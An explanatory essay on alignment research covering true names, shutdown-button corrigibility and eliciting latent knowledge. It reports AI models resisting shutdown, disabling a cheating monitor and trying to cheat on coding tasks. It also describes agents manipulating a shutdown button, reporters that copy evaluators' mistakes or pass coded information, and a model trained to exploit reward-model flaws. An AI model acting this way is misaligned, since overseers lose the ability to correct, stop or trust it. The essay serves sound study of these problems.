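After settling what an algorithm may assume, an author still has to define the terms in the problem statement. A strong search will find whatever satisfies a definition, including things the author never meant. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses the term "true name" for a mathematical definition that still captures the intended concept when a strong search optimises for it. In *Why Agent Foundations*, Wentworth argues that alignment probably depends on finding several true names.

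An AI trained on human judgements may learn to produce things that merely look good, as in Christiano's hacked-camera story, or learn a goal that matches people's labels only during training. Either error becomes serious when the AI optimises hard. Wentworth thinks Goodhart's law can still be escaped, although many people conclude that it can't because every measure is imperfect. He gives an example from engineering.

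### A device that leaks by radio

Suppose a device handles secret signals and gives off a faint radio signal. Its designers make sure the radio signal has zero correlation with the secret ones, but an adversary uses more complicated statistics to recover some of the secrets from it. The designers should have required zero mutual information, which would have made it impossible to learn anything about the secrets from the radio signal.

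Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For quantities X and Y it is

(E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]) / (σ_X σ_Y),

where E means the average and σ the standard deviation. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the radio signal be Y = X².

| X | Probability | Y | XY |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The averages of X and of XY are both 0, so the correlation between X and Y is 0. But an adversary who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who sees Y = 1 has only two possibilities left. The radio signal raises the adversary's chance of guessing X correctly from one third to two thirds.

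Mutual information counts any reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty about X, called its entropy, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The mutual information is the entropy of X minus the average entropy that remains after seeing Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Here H(X) is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. When Y is 0, which happens a third of the time, no uncertainty remains. When Y is 1, one bit remains. The average remaining entropy is therefore 0.667 bits, and Y carries 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits about X.

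Mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent. No calculation on Y can increase it, so I(X; g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function g. If I(X; Y) is zero, even an adversary with unlimited computing power can learn nothing about X from Y. Zero correlation doesn't guarantee this. In the example, Y has no correlation with X but a correlation of 1 with X².

Wentworth's "acid test" for a true name requires researchers to prove, both mathematically and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. For instance, people trust the modern definition of force largely because the law that force equals mass times acceleration has held up in a huge range of experiments.

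People sometimes solve a problem without such a definition. Markets produced good nails, and the one-time pad, an encryption method, seemed obviously secure, long before anyone had the mathematics to explain why. Wentworth accepts that researchers might also stumble on a way to align AI. But people also broke markets and codes by accident, often disastrously, because they didn't know which parts mattered. A badly aligned AI would look fine at first, so its makers might notice their mistake too late.

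The strength of this argument depends on how hard AI systems will push against their overseers. One commenter on the essay treated this pressure as unknown. In the commenter's view, alignment happens by default if there is none, better oversight may be enough if there is a moderate amount, and true names are necessary only if it is extreme.

### Precision and generality

Wentworth originally described a true name as a definition "sufficiently precise" to withstand optimisation. Scott Garrabrant, who helped devise the four-way classification of Goodhart failures, objected that precision is not what matters. In one sense, precision is the opposite of generality, and true names are unusually general. The leaking device example supports his objection, because zero correlation is just as precise a requirement as zero mutual information.

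Garrabrant thought that robustness to optimisation came closer to defining a true name but still wasn't right. Robustness follows from having a true name but doesn't define it, much as being hard to push follows from inertia but doesn't define it. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" in the essay and agreed that robustness doesn't fully define the idea. So "true name" doesn't have a full definition yet. Researchers can show that a candidate fails, as zero correlation does, but they have no formula for confirming that one is good.

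### Leaks that are only nearly zero

Another commenter objected that no engineer can achieve zero mutual information, or even confirm it. Physical signals nearly always affect each other slightly, and a finite sample cannot establish that two signals are independent. For example, two people might each toss a fair coin three times and both get heads, heads, tails. The mutual information between the coins, calculated from those tosses alone, is 0.918 bits, the same as between X and Y above.

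Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalisation, not approximation. Suppose a proxy u′ differs from the true utility u by less than ε for every option. Let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the option that is really best. Then

u(a) > u′(a) − ε ≥ u′(b) − ε > u(b) − 2ε.

Choosing *a* therefore loses less than 2ε, however strong the search is. The proof requires the error to be small everywhere, so it does not apply to the spiked proxy of Cross and colleagues.

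Even a small error can add up if the adversary can make many observations. Suppose a secret bit stays fixed and each radio pulse matches it with a probability of 51%. One pulse reveals only about 0.0003 bits of information about the secret. An adversary who records 10,000 independent pulses and takes the majority will identify the secret correctly about 98% of the time. Designers therefore have to set a tolerance for everything an adversary could record, not for a single pulse.

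Whoever chooses the definition also has to know what the adversary can see. Suppose the secret and the radio signal are two independent random bits, and the device uses extra electricity whenever they differ. The radio signal and the electricity use each have zero mutual information with the secret, but someone who measures both can work out the secret exactly.

One reader explained that a true name can protect against unknown ways of exploiting a known output, but not against an output the designers have overlooked. Requiring zero mutual information with the radio signal rules out every way of exploiting that signal, including ones nobody has thought of, but it doesn't help designers discover that the casing also vibrates. The reader still thought true names were valuable because they let designers prove things from stated assumptions, but doubted that they could make anything able to withstand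 unlimited optimisation.

A defender of Wentworth answered that the plan is to build AI that is on people's side, not to contain a hostile one, so nothing would be searching for every tiny flaw. The original objector replied that the radio example is about containing an adversary. Both points are fair. A designer can accept a rough definition if the system will help repair the definition's flaws, but has to know that it will help before relying on it to do so.

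### Whether human values have a true name

Human values raise stronger doubts. One commenter pointed out that a person's preferences are inconsistent and easy to manipulate, and may concern things that don't exist, such as ghosts. An AI that tried to satisfy those preferences as they are would face contradictions. If it instead did whatever the person would approve of afterwards, it could succeed by brainwashing them.

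Wentworth answered that researchers may only need a "pointer" to human values, a procedure that picks them out. For example, the value of a nail to its buyers is complicated, but a competitive market in which makers have reputations produces good nails, and economists can describe such a market with fairly simple mathematics. Another commenter objected that this works only in conditions like today's, and fails if a factory owner is too clever. Wentworth agreed but added that people can also use the mathematics to predict when the market will fail.

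Wentworth also warned against calling a subject messy just because nobody has found a simple way to describe it yet, a mistake he once made about biology. A long record of failure by capable people with strong incentives to succeed would be better evidence. This is reasonable, but it gives no positive reason to expect a true name for human values. The nail market is not very encouraging either, because a highly capable AI would resemble the factory owner who can get around the market.

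### Requirements for a shutdown button

Wentworth lists corrigibility as a possible substitute for a definition of human values. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual incentives to resist. Such a system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

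They didn't have a definition that implied all of this, so they studied a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. They listed what its utility function should do:

1. Make the agent shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. Give it no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. Give it no incentive to press the button itself or cause somebody else to.
4. Make it build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
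5. Otherwise, make it maximise U_N, the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals.

A machine that does nothing until somebody switches it off would satisfy the first four, so the list needs the fifth.

One simple approach is to score the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button, and to give it a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. The agent can lower this chance to 10% by deceiving the programmers, but the effort reduces the value of the task to 9. The expected score is then 5 + 0.5c for honesty and 8.1 + 0.1c for deception, so the agent does better by deceiving them if c is below 7.75. If c is above 10.25 and the same effort could instead raise the chance to 90%, the agent would do better by provoking people into pressing the button, and might do something harmful to alarm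 them.

As manipulation gets easier, the safe range for c shrinks towards exactly 10, the value of carrying on. That value also changes over time. For example, an agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutting down, so a reward that used to be right is now too low.

### How utility indifference works and fails

Utility indifference is meant to keep the reward right automatically. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An intelligent AI might take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent to the detonation.

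In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives U_S + f(a), where U_S is a utility function that rewards shutting down, a is the agent's first action, and

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

This correction adds the score the agent would have expected from U_N if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the score it expected from U_S. Its expected score for an action is therefore the same whether or not somebody presses the button. In the example above, honesty scores 10 and deception scores 9, so the agent no longer gains by deception.

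This meets requirement 1, because once somebody has pressed the button, the correction is fixed and the agent can only improve its score by shutting down properly. It also meets requirement 5 in a sense, because until somebody presses the button, the agent acts like one that maximises U_N and believes nobody will ever press it.

That apparent belief makes the agent fail the other requirements. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site and could make the machines stop when somebody presses the button. Because it acts as if nobody will press the button, it will not spend even the smallest amount of time or resources on adding this feature, so it fails requirement 4.

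Suppose U_N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm. It acts as though arranging to be shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news. This fails requirement 3. For the same reason, the agent would remove an arm that presses the button after heads, which fails requirement 2. An agent that could not reach the button might plan to do something destructive after every setback, so that people would press it.

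Soares and colleagues had nevertheless proved that this agent never takes a manipulative action that changes the chance of a press but makes the agent do worse when nobody presses the button. The proof is correct, but building the arm makes the agent do *better* when nobody presses the button, so it falls outside the formal description of manipulation. They had warned that many manipulative actions might not fit that description.

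The paper also notes a tension between requirements 4 and 5, since the list doesn't specify how much of U_N the agent should give up to keep other machines obedient. It is also unclear what shutting down involves. An agent halfway through a construction job might endanger people nearby if it stops all its machinery at once, but taking everything apart safely could require it to keep running for days.

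Even a request to shut down can be ambiguous. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. But when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

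### Newer formal results

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown that the difficulty extends beyond Soares and colleagues' set-up. The first of his three theorems, as Thorstad presents it, assumes that an agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and is indifferent to tampering with the button in itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press.

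According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), these theorems reveal a trade-off, because the qualities that make an agent useful, including patience and the ability to tell options apart, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. It proposes relying on outside controls that work without the agent's cooperation, such as limits on what the system can do.

Designers could also try to build agents that violate one of Thornley's assumptions. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would prefer to eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when asked. The dog's general preferences differ from its preferences once its owner has made a request.

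Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements across a certain class of environments. These contain a shutdown action, an action that replaces all future rewards with a higher constant, and catastrophes that the reward mistakenly scores as positive. Nayebi instead proposes five rewards, in order of priority:

- waiting for human approval
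- keeping the off switch working
- telling the truth
- avoiding irreversible effects
- doing the task

Each reward has a weight, and the gaps between the weights stop the task from overriding safety. For example, if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and any irreversible act loses a full point, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. If the agent acts without waiting, it loses 14 points, because its score for waiting, which has a weight of 7, falls from 1 to −1. It could gain at most 13 points from truthfulness, caution and the task combined, so it waits. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game, the best policy meets every requirement except the fourth, which does not arise.

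The weighted total is still a single number, so this does not overturn the impossibility proof. It works because the game has no action that overwrites the rewards.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, modifies an existing goal instead. The agent gets the power to refuse any update at no cost, including a shutdown request. Its reward for an action is then

(value of the action under the old goal if the agent refuses updates) + δ if it accepts them,

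where δ is a small bonus. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, although the first term already includes a forecast of long-term results.

Suppose an agent is heading for a target and may receive a shutdown signal on the way. It can go straight to the target or detour to disable the signal. The example below shows how the transformation works, using made-up values and a δ of 0.1.

| Action | Old goal | Transformed goal |
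|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Take the detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if asked. The transformation also seems to deal with the coin. The agent gains nothing by building the arm, because its reward is calculated as if it would ignore the button, and tails would still be worth 0. Utility indifference is based on what happens if nobody presses the button, and the agent can influence whether anyone does. Hudson's version is based on what would happen if the agent refused to obey the button. Soares and colleagues had suggested that some change of this kind might help.

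Hudson shows that the transformation meets every requirement except the fourth, and extends it to cover that one. But the extension assumes that designers already know which actions create incorrigible agents, and finding that out is much of what makes the fourth requirement hard. The transformation also doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates if it loses nothing by doing so. An agent may still cut off its overseers as an unintended side effect, or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

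Researchers don't entirely agree on the list of requirements either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) leaves out the requirement about new agents. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Vincent Conitzer goes further and proposes an agent whose main goal is to be switched off, as *The Law of Stop* describes. Two proofs of corrigibility may therefore rely on different requirements, which is worth checking before comparing them.

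### Checking a candidate definition

Someone choosing a definition can start by working out what it implies for each of the cases that prompted it. This takes some effort because, as the small arm shows, an action can be obviously manipulative and still fall outside a formal definition of manipulation.

Another attempt to formalise corrigibility failed much more badly. One researcher proposed an AI that maximises people's power, reasoning that people have power if things go better, by a given set of values, when they act on those values than when they act on others. The formula subtracted one imagined case from another, and the person's actions matched their real values only in the subtracted case. An AI could therefore raise its score by making the world as bad as possible whenever people's actions matched their values, as they normally do. The researcher found the mistake, which other readers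 had missed, while working through a toy problem, and withdrew the formula.

Another test of a definition is whether a trivial or useless system satisfies it. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive every update never changes which actions are best. A goal that rewards everything equally meets this definition, because every action is always equally good. An agent with that goal might do nothing useful, or block every update. The same loophole let Worley's indifferent AI count as aligned with everybody. Hudson closes it by including the bonus for accepting updates in the transformed goals and separately proving that performance doesn't suffer.

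A system can satisfy the definition and still do harm. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people, for example if they approve a bad plan. In Hudson's experiments, three language models received coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. This corrigibility gave people a chance to stop the cheating but did not make the models honest, and they still tried to cheat about 92% of the time.

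Finally, a definition may hold exactly in theory but only approximately in a trained system, so its author needs to know how fast the guarantee weakens. In Nayebi's one-step game, with the weights above, the chance of a safety failure is at most about 2.3 times the combined error from learning the rewards and planning, so an error of 0.01 allows a failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

Nayebi's guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker than it first appears. It requires each safety margin to exceed

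2Bγ / (1 − γ),

where B is at least the sum of the four safety weights and γ is the value the agent places on a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. The smallest margin is always less than the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ < 1 − γ, which means that γ is below 1/9. Such an agent hardly plans ahead at all. Even then, the bound on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra step, so after a handful of steps it will usually exceed 100% and guarantee nothing.

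## Stating the problem of making a model report what it knows

Honesty is a narrower aim than corrigibility, and researchers have tried to state one version of it as a formal problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that people cannot check. They called this problem ELK and posed it mostly through examples. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later defined the problem formally and proved theorems about it.

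### The diamond in the vault

In the 2021 example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. As in Christiano's earlier story about hacked cameras, a predictor in the system forecasts what the camera will show, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly. It may therefore choose a plan that puts a false picture in front of the camera while the diamond disappears.

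If a thief covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, the predictor must somehow take the picture into account to predict that the camera will still show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues want to make use of this, so they add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

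The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer harder questions honestly. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and gives the answer a person who saw them would give.

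| Case | Camera shows | Diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond | Still there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | Gone | "No" | "No" |
| Theft behind a perfect picture | Diamond | Gone | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data can include only the first two cases, because people would label the last one wrongly. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score, so the score can't be used to pick out the honest one. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator scores higher than the honest reporter, because it copies their mistakes.

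### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a better training strategy by playing a game. This applies Christiano's general method to the problem. A builder proposes a strategy, and a breaker describes a world in which it might fail. The builder then says which reporter they hope to get in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can ask for more detail, and wins the round by showing that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that training would favour the good reporter.

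In the breaker's usual world, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. For example, an arrow might run from "a thief enters" to "the alarm sounds". Real networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why an honest reporter would be impossible in this simple case.

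The builder might start by improving the data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the answer wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it misses an attack based on physics that no person knows.

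The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker answers that teaching people might take far more computing than training the predictor did. For instance, a network that predicts how a protein folds may take much less computing to train than one that can also explain why. A competitive method can use only a limited amount of computing, so the reporter only has to simulate people with as much understanding as that amount can give them. Imitative generalisation would instead search directly for the best model that people can use. But as in Christiano's story about atoms, that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

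Improving the training data does not solve the problem, because the breaker can always describe a reporter that simulates a better-informed person. The builder therefore tries regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training score so that training favours one of two reporters whose answers are equally good.

The breaker can defeat a penalty on complexity by making the predictor's concepts more remote from human ones. The penalty is meant to favour the translator, which only has to encode how the predictor represents each concept, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that move or flicker. To recognise an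 object, the translator has to store its whole pattern of cells, which could take about a million bits for a pattern of a million cells. The simulator only has to encode how the object behaves, and "moves diagonally at a steady speed" is a short description however large the object is. If the objects are large enough, the penalty favours the simulator.

A penalty on computing time has a better chance of favoring the translator, which can reuse the predictor's results, while the simulator has to run inference in the human model from the beginning. But translation takes longer as the predictor grows, while simulation might stay fast if the questions people ask are easy to answer within their own model. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less convincing than the earlier ones, because somebody might design questions that make simulation slow.

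The builder could also penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor calculates late. The predictor calculates the video last, so the simulator should get a larger penalty. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has rigged the camera, the predictor can calculate what people will believe before it calculates whether the theft will happen. A reporter can therefore reduce its penalty by answering "yes" as soon as the predictor's results show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

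Another approach is to compare the reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose an innocent-looking action has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera, but people think the chance is 1%. Separately, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. After this action, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as it should if the two are independent. The human simulator sees a safe-looking diamond in half the cases and, like the people it simulates, finds the two explanations equally likely. It therefore reports each in about 25% of cases. If they were independent, both would happen together about 6% of the time, but the simulator reports both in only about 0.25%, because one explanation is enough for each video. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5%, which is the share among videos where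 the diamond looks safe.)

Training could penalise this odd pattern. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates people and then adjusts its answers to hide the pattern. The reporter must know where the human model goes wrong, but it might learn that from a model only slightly larger than the human one and far smaller than the predictor. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as "very far from watertight", so the builder has not clearly lost this round.

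### Ontology identification

An ontology here is the set of concepts that a person or system uses to represent the world. Christiano and colleagues use *ontology identification* for the special case of ELK in which the predictor reasons by inference in a probabilistic model, and the main difficulty is working out how that model corresponds to the human one. The Alignment Research Center described finding this correspondence as the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report*.

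The predictor might use finer concepts than people do, such as atoms instead of solid objects. It might also use coarser ones, forecasting social trends without representing any individual. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy concepts that are neither finer nor coarser, because they already saw computations inside language models that nobody could recognise.

Sometimes the right translation is easy to state. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the reporter can find the diamond by checking every point. But Christiano and colleagues had no general rule for what a translation should do, or a precise reason to expect one to exist. Instead, they chose examples with a clear correct answer.

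They also did not know how much of ELK this special case covers, and thought it might be anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty. A predictor might also train a smaller model inside itself as it works. The reporter would then have to extract what the inner model knows, which is the same problem again.

### What the 2021 problem statement leaves open

The appendix to the 2021 report states the problem more carefully. The input is a network architecture, a loss function (the score that training tries to lower), and a training algorithm. The solver has to supply a modified architecture that can also answer questions, and a modified way to train it. The solution succeeds if training takes a similar amount of computing to the original, and the finished network runs about as fast, does its original task about as well, and never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse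 than another.

This fills in much more than "train an AI that does not deceive us" does. "Similar" has no number attached, but a solver could pick one. The test for success is harder to complete, because Christiano and colleagues had no definition of knowledge. They instead listed signs that together make a strong case that a network knew better:

- The question is about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand.
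- The two answers are very different.
- The network can predict how people use the relevant words.
- Some feature of its computation tracks the fact, and the network performs better because of it.

They did not claim that knowledge requires all of these, or that anyone could test for them in an arbitrary network. They wrote that until someone solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

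Christiano and colleagues also restricted ELK to straightforward questions, without saying exactly which ones those are. In one example, tiny machines in Bob's brain affect what he says. If somebody asks him for a random number and the machines make him say 7, a reporter may attribute this to chance, because people had no further explanation in mind. But if somebody asks him for the capital of France and the machines make him say "Paris", reporting that he remembered it from school would be plainly wrong. Other questions have no clear answer. People who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu might ask a system that knows about viruses whether there was miasma at a party. Christiano and colleagues would not accept any answer to this question as a counterexample.

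Deciding how strange a counterexample may be also takes some judgement. In principle, the breaker can use any world that is logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely. But Christiano and colleagues set aside a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expected ordinary regularisation to prevent it. Yet they let the breaker make the predictor as complicated as necessary, while admitting that the physical world has only finite complexity.

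They could still reject proposals. When a thief has taken the diamond and the predictor relies on that fact to predict the video, almost any reasonable definition of knowledge would imply that the predictor knows the diamond is gone. A counterexample like this defeats a proposal without anyone having to settle the borderline cases. The restriction helps less with accepting a proposal. If the only remaining failures were ones where people disagreed about whether the network knew better, somebody would have to decide whether those failures mattered, though Christiano and colleagues would have counted reaching that point as significant progress.

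Experimenters can avoid the question of what a model knows by giving it the knowledge themselves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gave a language model a second, honest persona that reports on the model's behaviour. One test used a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit made-up flaws in a reward model. Because the experimenters knew what the model had learned, they could score the test without a general theory of knowledge. The persona detected the hidden behaviour with 96% accuracy, though some of this may have come from shortcuts in the training data.

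Because the problem is restricted to straightforward questions, a reporter could pass while missing subtle manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a skillfully chosen advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote themselves to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong to the viewer at any stage. Christiano and colleagues hoped to handle such cases separately, by checking whether the viewer would have reached the same conclusion after seeing other advertisements. They also thought that honest answers to straightforward questions might be enough to keep people safe while they worked out what they wanted, but presented this as a rough hope.

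### What the prize contest produced

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid outsiders to play the builder. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 if it survived every known counterexample, even if the judges then found a new one that defeated it. The top prize of $50,000 was for an especially promising idea that ARC had not considered, or for one that took a new idea to defeat. The rules listed features that a difficult world could have, such as a predictor that is far larger than the human model but has a much shorter description.

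The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reported that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the judges, but most explored approaches ARC had already considered. The judges had a counterexample for each main family of proposals.

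| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task | The reporter passes on coded information in answers that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's internal state barely changes | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so adding "not" is a tiny change with a large effect |
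| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, changing each one as little as possible | A predictor acquires a completely new way of representing the world, and simulating people takes a smaller change than translating it |
| Alter the predictor's state to match a different answer, and check that the consequences are plausible | The reporter detects the alteration and says what a person would expect in that case |

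The argument for penalising sudden changes shows why these ideas were attractive. Suppose a thief takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then halves the time with each new attempt. The tenth attempt takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames. It is nearly identical to the ninth, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers for both, but a human simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

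The judges admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. They were unsure whether a proposal deserved a prize if it failed because of a counterexample that had the same structure as a known one but was not technically the same. The contest's test of success was therefore only partly defined, although this mattered less for deciding that no entry had solved the problem.

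Some entrants proposed training a model on labels from increasingly careful evaluators, telling it which evaluator produced each label, and then asking for a perfect evaluator's answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models. It trains them on several levels of oversight and then asks them to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The ARC judges had objected to the earlier proposals that a model might learn how each real evaluator produces labels, and behave badly when asked about an evaluator who never produced any. This objection doesn't show that the method fails on current models, but good results at the levels of oversight used in training aren't enough to answer it, since a model with this flaw would get them too.

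### A small causal influence diagram

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to state ELK formally. The name comes from *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman, 1994). Heckerman wanted one diagram to show both what causes what and what a decision-maker can do about it. In the version Friedl and colleagues use, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions, and diamonds for the scores that decisions earn. An arrow into a circle or diamond shows what that fact or score depends on, and an arrow into a square shows what the decision-maker can see.

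Their main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. A simplified version has these arrows:

- from *sunshine* to *thermometer reading*
- from *thermometer reading* and *question* to *answer*
- from *thermometer reading*, *question* and *answer* to *score*

There is no arrow from *sunshine* to *score*, because the developers cannot see the sunshine and so cannot base the score on it. Friedl and colleagues call such a variable latent for the developers. A variable that the developers can see is observable.

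To add some numbers, suppose that 40% of days are sunny, and that the thermometer reads "warm" on 80% of sunny days and 30% of cloudy ones. The chance of sunshine after a warm reading is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.64.

After a cold reading, it is 0.16. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the agent's own causal model, given what the agent can see. An agent that has learned these numbers is honest if it says "sunny" after a warm reading, even though that answer is wrong on 36% of such days.

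The diagram also represents changes in the world. If the thermometer jams and always reads "warm", the reading no longer carries any information, so the chance of sunshine is back to 40% and the honest answer is now "cloudy". Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every such change, and call it *robustly capable* if each of those policies earns the highest expected score.

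A training strategy consists of a score that depends only on observable variables, a way to collect data, and an algorithm that uses the data to turn an initial agent into a trained agent. The strategy solves ELK if the trained agent can answer questions about every variable in the diagram, is robustly capable at its training task, and is honest.

Friedl and colleagues state the capability condition for the "(pre)training utility". If this utility includes a fallible evaluator's marks for answers, nothing can satisfy the definition, because an agent that always earns the highest mark has to repeat the evaluator's mistakes. The condition therefore only makes sense if it refers to the agent's original task.

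### What the theorems establish

Friedl and colleagues first ask when rewarding true answers also produces honest ones. They prove that if an agent's observations settle the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt. If an agent's score falls short of the best possible by less than δ under every change to its environment, the probabilities in its model are wrong by at most about Cδ, where C is a constant. Because the observations settle the answer, the true answer has probability 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. When δ is below 1/(2C), this is more than half, so the agent's best guess is right.

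The result holds for almost all environments of a certain kind, in which the agent makes one decision, its answer affects only its score, and the best policy depends on the state of the world. The weather example fails the requirement about observations, because a warm reading leaves the sunshine uncertain. The vault example may fail the requirement that the answer affect only the score, because the reporter's answers help determine which plan the system carries out.

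The remaining theorems are about evaluators who make mistakes. Suppose the evaluator in the vault example sees only the camera feed, while the agent can also tell whether a screen covers the camera. In 2% of training cases, a thief has put up a screen and taken the diamond. The evaluator marks "still there" as correct in all of these cases, so an honest agent gets 98% of the marks and an agent that predicts the evaluator gets 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator's mistakes are predictable in this way, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. They call an agent that predicts the evaluator an *evaluation simulator*, a more general term for the human simulator. If the evaluator's mistakes were random, an honest agent could still get the most marks.

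Their main impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer.

1. In training, the two answers always agree, so both goals have the same best policies.
2. An agent that always pursues the evaluator's answer is therefore as capable in training as an honest one.
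3. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce either of them.
4. When the evaluator is wrong after training, the simulator repeats the mistake.

The proof is sound, but it depends mostly on step 3. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it might produce either. The theorem then implies that a strategy that could produce any capable agent could produce this dishonest one. It doesn't show how likely that is, or that every strategy is indifferent. The title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is therefore much stronger than the result. Even so, the theorem makes precise ARC's suspicion, which it had shared with contest entrants, that better data alone is unlikely to solve ELK and that the training score probably has to depend on the model's structure.

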